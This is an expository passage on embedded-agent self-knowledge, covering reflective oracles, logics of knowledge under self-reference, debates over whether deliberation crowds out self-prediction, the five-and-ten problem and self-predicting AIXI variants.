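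*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of notes on agents that consider modifying themselves, allows an agent to be slightly wrong about what it will choose later. It shows that this error is added to the error in the agent's final comparison without growing, so an agent could tolerate imperfect knowledge of its future choices. For the error to disappear, it must shrink to 0 as the agent learns, uniformly across the modifications the agent considers, and the notes do not show that it will.

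### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 for agents that reason about others as powerful as themselves. No ordinary program can predict every program that is able to consult it, because one of them could ask what it is going to do and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Let M be a program of this kind that always outputs 0 or 1. Asked whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle follows these rules:

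- if the probability is above p, it answers "yes";
- if the probability is below p, it answers "no";
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with a probability above 0.8, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the probability were above 0.8, the oracle would always answer "yes", and M would never output 1. If it were below 0.8, the oracle would always answer "no", and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so the probability is exactly 0.8, and the oracle answers "yes" with a probability of 0.2. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some choice of answer probabilities is consistent for all programs at once.

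An agent can use the oracle to learn, to any precision, how likely it is to perform an act. For M, the oracle answers "yes" at a threshold of 0.79 and "no" at 0.81, and only its answer at exactly 0.8 is useless. Agents that use the same oracle can also predict each other this way, without a hierarchy in which each agent understands only weaker ones.

No computer can implement a reflective oracle, although a computer can approximate some of them in the limit. The rules for these oracles also leave some answers open. For example, if a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 if and only if the answer is "yes", then its probability of outputting 1 can consistently be 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the oracle. Agents can therefore rely on each other's predictions only if they share an oracle. The oracle predicts only what programs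 output, so an agent can use it to predict what its successor will do, but must judge for itself whether that would be safe.

### Dropping positive introspection

Ahrenbach responds by changing the logic of knowledge. He says a logic "crashes" if its axioms imply Löb's theorem for an operator whose accessibility relation leads from every world to at least one world. He claims that S5, Hintikka's S4 and KD45 (the usual logic of consistent belief with both kinds of introspection) all crash for agents that can understand self-referential sentences.

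S4 by itself is consistent, because it has models. Ahrenbach's derivation needs an extra premise, that for every φ there is a sentence ψ that the agent knows to be equivalent to Kψ → φ. S4 does not provide such sentences, because its K is an operator rather than a predicate.

Ahrenbach accepts that excluding self-referential sentences avoids the inconsistency, but thinks the resulting logic is too limited to describe people. He therefore concludes that one cannot combine S4 with unrestricted self-reference. To allow self-reference, he proposes two "Löb-safe" logics without positive introspection. In both, knowledge is true and implies belief, and beliefs are consistent. The first adds that an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it doesn't know φ. The second adds the weaker condition that an agent believes φ only if it does not know that it doesn't know φ. He rejects the stronger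 principle that people believe they know whatever they believe, because he thinks it describes overconfident people. That principle also caused trouble for negative introspection.

Ahrenbach's two logics block the proof of Löb's theorem, but they are still inconsistent if the language includes a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to "the agent does not know λ". In both logics, whatever the agent knows is true and the agent knows every theorem. Montague's argument derives a contradiction from these two principles and λ alone. Without such sentences in the language, S4 was already consistent.

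Dropping positive introspection is more useful when modelling belief alone. One model without it has two worlds, each accessible only from the other, with λ true at just one of them. At both worlds, λ is true if and only if the agent does not believe λ. The agent's beliefs are consistent, although it is always wrong about λ. But Ahrenbach's first condition linking belief to knowledge rules out this model too.

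### Tolerances and margins for error

The tolerances in these models resemble Williamson's margins for error. In the tree model, an observer can rule out a height only if it is more than five inches from the true one. A logical inductor reliably places its own probability inside or outside an interval only if that probability is more than δₙ from both endpoints.

Unlike margins for error, however, these tolerances do not add up with each further "knows that". Suppose an agent that satisfies the reflection principle gives φ a probability of 0.7. It is certain that its probability for φ is between 0.6 and 0.8. Since the sentence it is certain of has a probability of 1, the principle applies again, and the agent is certain that its probability for that sentence is above 0.999. Repeating this any number of times never widens the interval for φ. The agent lacks exact knowledge of its certainty,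 but it has approximate self-knowledge at every order. The descending systems T₃, T₂, T₁ and T₀ are more like the tree, because each step uses up one of the systems.

The two limits also have different causes. Better eyesight would reduce the observer's margin, and the tree's height does not depend on the observer's estimate. The agent's tolerances can be arbitrarily small, but no improvement in its access to its own mind could remove them for every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, the person will give this very claim a probability below 80%. As the person becomes more confident in the claim, it becomes less likely to be true.

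## Can an agent know in advance what it will choose?

An agent that treats itself as part of the world regards its own choice as a fact like any other, so it might know what it will choose before it has finished deciding. It would then have little reason to consider the alternatives, just as a person who is certain of staying at home this evening has little reason to ask what would happen if they went out.

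### Acts inside worlds

*The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* uses a relational model in which each world specifies the agent's act, the outcome and the external facts. It interprets "if I do a, the outcome will be x" as "either I will not do a, or the outcome will be x". The agent knows this conditional when the outcome is x at every accessible world where the agent does a.

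If the agent knows that it will do a, every accessible world contains a, and none shows what would follow from doing b instead. The agent then knows every conditional that begins "if I do b", including "if I do b, I will win" and "if I do b, I will lose". Probabilities don't help, because the expected value of b depends on how likely each outcome is given b, and the usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of b, which is zero.

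An agent deciding whether to introspect on p cannot know that it is about to do so unless it already knows that it knows p, because introspecting on p requires knowing p. It can know that it will wait, but then it knows only trivially what introspecting would do.

### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

Some philosophers claim that nobody can predict a choice while making it. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions:

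- Weak thesis: an agent that is choosing among some options does not give any of them a probability of 0 or 1.
- Strong thesis: it does not give them probabilities at all.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the strong thesis. Gilboa (1999), in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, reaches a related conclusion from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One argument is that identical rational players should cooperate because they will choose alike. Gilboa thinks this argument, sound or not, reveals a possible inconsistency in standard models of knowledge and decision, which should not assume that agents know their own choices.

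The weak thesis is enough to avoid the trivial conditionals, since each option then occurs at some accessible world. The strong thesis rules out much more, because it also restricts probabilities for events that depend on the choice. Suppose someone thinks they are 30% likely to be late overall, 50% likely if they walk and 10% likely if they take the bus. These figures imply a 50% probability that they will walk, so if they must not have a probability for walking, they must give up one of the other three.

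### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn's main argument assumes that a probability is a betting rate, the ratio of the price of a fair bet to its prize. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with an agent that slightly prefers B to A, but would do A for a net gain of more than 4. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 offers a gain of 5, so the agent accepts it and does A. A bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6 offers a gain of only 2, so the agent declines. Both bets have a price-to-prize ratio of two thirds. Since the agent's decision depends on the gain rather than the ratio, the agent has no betting rate for A, and hence no probability for it.

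This assumes the agent is certain it will do A if it takes the attractive bet. An agent less sure of its own rationality might decline for fear of losing the 10. But an agent that is certain it will act rationally, and can work out which act is rational, already knows what it will do, which contradicts the weak thesis.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) supposes that the agent chooses the bet and the act together. If it prefers a to b, it can safely pay up to the full prize for a bet on a, because it can guarantee a win by doing a. Its betting rate for a is therefore 1. If that rate is also its probability for a, it is certain that it will do a, and Levi's version of the weak thesis implies that b is not an option. Only rational acts would then be available, so principles of rational choice would rule nothing out. Levi concludes that agents should not assign probabilities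 to the acts they are choosing between.

Rabinowicz replies that an agent can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, the agent may want to bet that it will do a and then do a, but not want the bet by itself. Levi answers that an agent considering the bet by itself is no longer deciding between a and b. This fairly describes the choice he has in mind, but it weakens the link between the betting rate and belief, because the agent pays the full price whatever it expected beforehand, knowing it can make the bet win.

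Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could measure the missing probability, P(A). The agent agrees on a price C for a ticket that pays S if the agent does A, and the other party then decides whether the agent must buy the ticket or sell it. Buying is worth P(A)S − C to the agent, and selling is worth C − P(A)S. If the agent has no idea which it will have to do, and judges the agreement by the worse case, it accepts only if C = P(A)S. The agreement gives it no extra motive to do A, because it might end up on either side. The method fails if the agent suspects which side it will be on.

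Bets are therefore a poor way to measure these probabilities, but agents may still have them. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) argues that whether the strong thesis holds depends on how degrees of belief are defined. If they are defined as whatever an agent's choices among gambles reveal, then an agent has none about its present choice, because a bet on an act only adds a reward to that act. Other definitions allow an agent to have degrees of belief about what it is choosing.

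### Beliefs that make themselves true

Another, simpler defence of the strong thesis is that these probabilities are useless, because people choose the act they like best, however likely they are to choose it. Rabinowicz gives two possible uses for them. An agent can save time by not thinking hard about options it is unlikely to take. And if leaning towards either of two options is evidence that the other would be better, changing probabilities can explain why the agent keeps changing its mind.

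The decision theorist James M. Joyce goes further and argues that deliberation requires beliefs about one's own decisions. These beliefs are self-fulfilling. If believing "I will decide on A" leads the agent to decide on A, and believing the opposite leads it to decide against A, then either belief will be justified once the agent has it. As A comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on A, and once it is certain, it has decided. Joyce still rejects the inference "I will probably do this, so I should", and does not use an act's probability to calculate its value.

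Joyce also holds that while people deliberate, they may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova states the disputed thesis in terms of such evidence. Liu and Price argue that Joyce therefore agrees with the other side on the main point and differs mostly in counting intentions as beliefs.

Alan Hájek rejects the thesis altogether in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He objects that an agent's probabilities would have to disappear when it starts deliberating and return when it stops. He also finds it odd that onlookers could predict a choice when the person making it, who has better evidence, could not. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) replies by comparing a deliberating agent to Miss Marple as she paces the garden, considering new evidence about a murder. Before lunch she was 75% confident that the butler did it, but it would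 be misleading to report that figure while she is reconsidering. The comparison makes a temporary gap in an agent's probabilities seem less strange, but Marple is responding to new evidence, which starting to deliberate does not by itself provide.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues against the idea, inherited from Kant, that people predict and decide from separate standpoints. It considers people who predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. For example, a person offered either five or ten dollars can be sure of taking the ten and still see that taking the five would leave them worse off. They are sure because they have compared the two, and they know what the five would be worth from how money works, not from worlds they still consider possible. An agent that knows its own choice needs some such independent way of knowing what its other options would lead to.

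### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that relies on proof may lack such a source. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take 5 or 10 dollars and cares only about money. The agent knows its own program and the environment's, and the environment pays exactly what the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof that taking 5 yields some amount x and taking 10 yields a smaller amount y. If it finds one, it takes 5. Otherwise, it takes 10.

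The agent takes 5 if it has enough time to search. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the agent can find. It then takes 5.
2. Since it takes 5, it gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. Since it does not take 10, the second half is true as well, because a material conditional with a false "if" clause is true.
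4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's formal system can prove this, because it can reason about the agent's program.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

The agent makes no logical mistake, and S is true. But "if it takes 10, it gets 0" is true only because the agent takes 5, and the agent takes 5 because it has proved S. More thinking does not help, because the proof stays valid.

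Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs about what the two acts yield, starting with the shortest, accepts any it finds, and takes the better act. Here it takes the 10, because the correct proof is very short. But if the environment is harder to predict, a misleading proof like the one above can be shorter than the correct one.

### Acting against one's own predictions

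Researchers in agent foundations have proposed a rule that blocks the misleading proof. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take 10. If it finds one, it takes 10 immediately. Otherwise, it does the same for 5.

Suppose the agent's system proves that the agent will not take 10, and the proof is short enough for the agent to find. The agent then takes 10. The system can also prove that the agent takes 10, by following the agent's program step by step, so the system is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no such proof.

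The rule also excludes S. The system can prove that taking 10 yields 10, so if it proved that taking 10 yields 0, it could also prove that the agent will not take 10. An agent that searches far enough when it applies the rule would find that second proof and take 10. In a consistent system, the agent therefore never finds a proof of S, or of any other sentence that makes 5 look better, and it takes 10.

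With only two acts, an agent that proves it will take one also proves that it will not take the other. The agent therefore cannot find out by proof what it will do before it decides. But an observer who assumes that the system is consistent can follow the argument above and predict that the agent will take 10. The agent's own system can prove this too, but the proof is too long for the agent to find in time. A relational model cannot represent this kind of ignorance, because its agents know every consequence of what they know.

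The rule creates a problem for agents that want to approve a successor. If the successor follows the rule and one of its options is harmful, any proof in its system that it will avoid that option must be too long for it to find.

*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* uses a similar argument to explain why choices feel open. No ordinary program can correctly predict every program that consults it, though such a program can predict one that always follows the prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that an outside predictor with full information about a freely choosing agent and its situation still cannot always predict what the agent will do, even though the agent never chooses at random.

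Uncertainty about one's own acts is not enough for good decisions, however. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would make it do other disastrous things too. It can calculate an expected value for going right, but that value reflects the damage rather than the path. If the agent goes left for this reason, its reasoning is flawed. An agent can instead deliberately try each act with some small probability and learn from experience what the acts do, but only if it faces similar decisions many times.

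### Knowledge as freedom to act

Scott Garrabrant has proposed a definition of knowledge on which no agent with a real choice can know what it will do. Let a policy be a function that assigns an act to every possible environment, and let P be the set of policies the agent could carry out. A fact is a question with one answer in each environment, such as whether it is raining. The agent knows the fact if it can make its policy depend on the answer:

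for any way of assigning a policy in P to each answer, the policy "find the answer, then follow the policy assigned to it" is also in P.

By this definition, Zoe knows whether there is a dog in the yard if she can make her acts depend on it in every such way.

Suppose the fact is which act the agent takes, and the agent could always do a and could always do b. If it knew the fact, it could also follow the policy "do b in environments where I do a, and do a in all others". No agent can follow this policy, so the agent does not know its own act. An agent with only one available policy, however, knows everything, because it has no policies to combine. Garrabrant finds this odd and admits he cannot explain what it means to say that an agent "could" carry out a policy.

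The definition applies to an answer across all environments, whereas the operator K applies to a sentence at one world. In the three-world example, the agent does not know whether p is true, because it cannot tell at world 2. If we added the answer "unknown" for world 2 and the agent knew this new fact, it could do one thing when it knows p, another when it knows ¬p, and a third when it knows neither. It would then automatically have introspection about p.

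A general account of knowing what one knows is harder, because the agent's knowledge depends on the whole set P. Three environments and two acts give 8 policies and 256 sets of policies, far too many for each set to have its own environment. Garrabrant suggests restricting the possible sets from the start.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take the opposite approach and make an agent's predictions of its own acts part of how it chooses. They extend AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that does not know which environment it is in. In AIXI, the agent and the environment take turns. The agent performs an act a, and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. A hypothesis ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept after history h and act a. The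 agent averages over all hypotheses, weighted by how credible they are:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a).

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. The hypotheses say nothing about which act it will choose.

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with universes, which assign probabilities to the agent's acts as well as its percepts. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself in the same way as about everything else, and its own acts are evidence about which universe it is in. This matters when the agent meets others like itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that an agent thinks it 45% likely that both will cooperate, 45% likely that both will defect, 5% likely that only it will cooperate, and 5% likely that only the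 other player will.

| The agent's act | Probability that the other player cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| defect | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The agent cooperates, but it would defect if it thought the other player equally likely to cooperate either way, because it would then expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues accept the cooperating agent's reasoning, which follows evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act brings about, and so should defect.

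Their main result about behaviour assumes that each agent's prior gives the true universe positive weight, a condition known as a grain of truth. Groups of such agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions.

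A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when agents model each other. If we add one agent's policy to another's hypotheses, the second agent's best policy may change. We must then add that new policy to the first agent's hypotheses, which may change the first agent's policy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove the existence of the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor. Its hypotheses include every computable universe, with more weight on simpler ones. Universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions, so its prior favours some similarity between itself and others.

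These agents satisfy the weak thesis in one respect. For each possible act, there are computable universes in which the agent performs it, so every act starts with a nonzero probability and the agent can calculate what to expect from it. But as the agent becomes confident about what it will do, its expectations about other acts depend on universes it considers very unlikely, as in the cosmic ray example. A grain of truth makes its predictions accurate for the histories that occur, but those may never include the other acts. A subjective equilibrium requires only that the agent's policy be nearly best by its own beliefs. The definition therefore allows an agent that always takes the 5 dollars, correctly predicts that it will, and remains wrong about what it would get by taking the 10.
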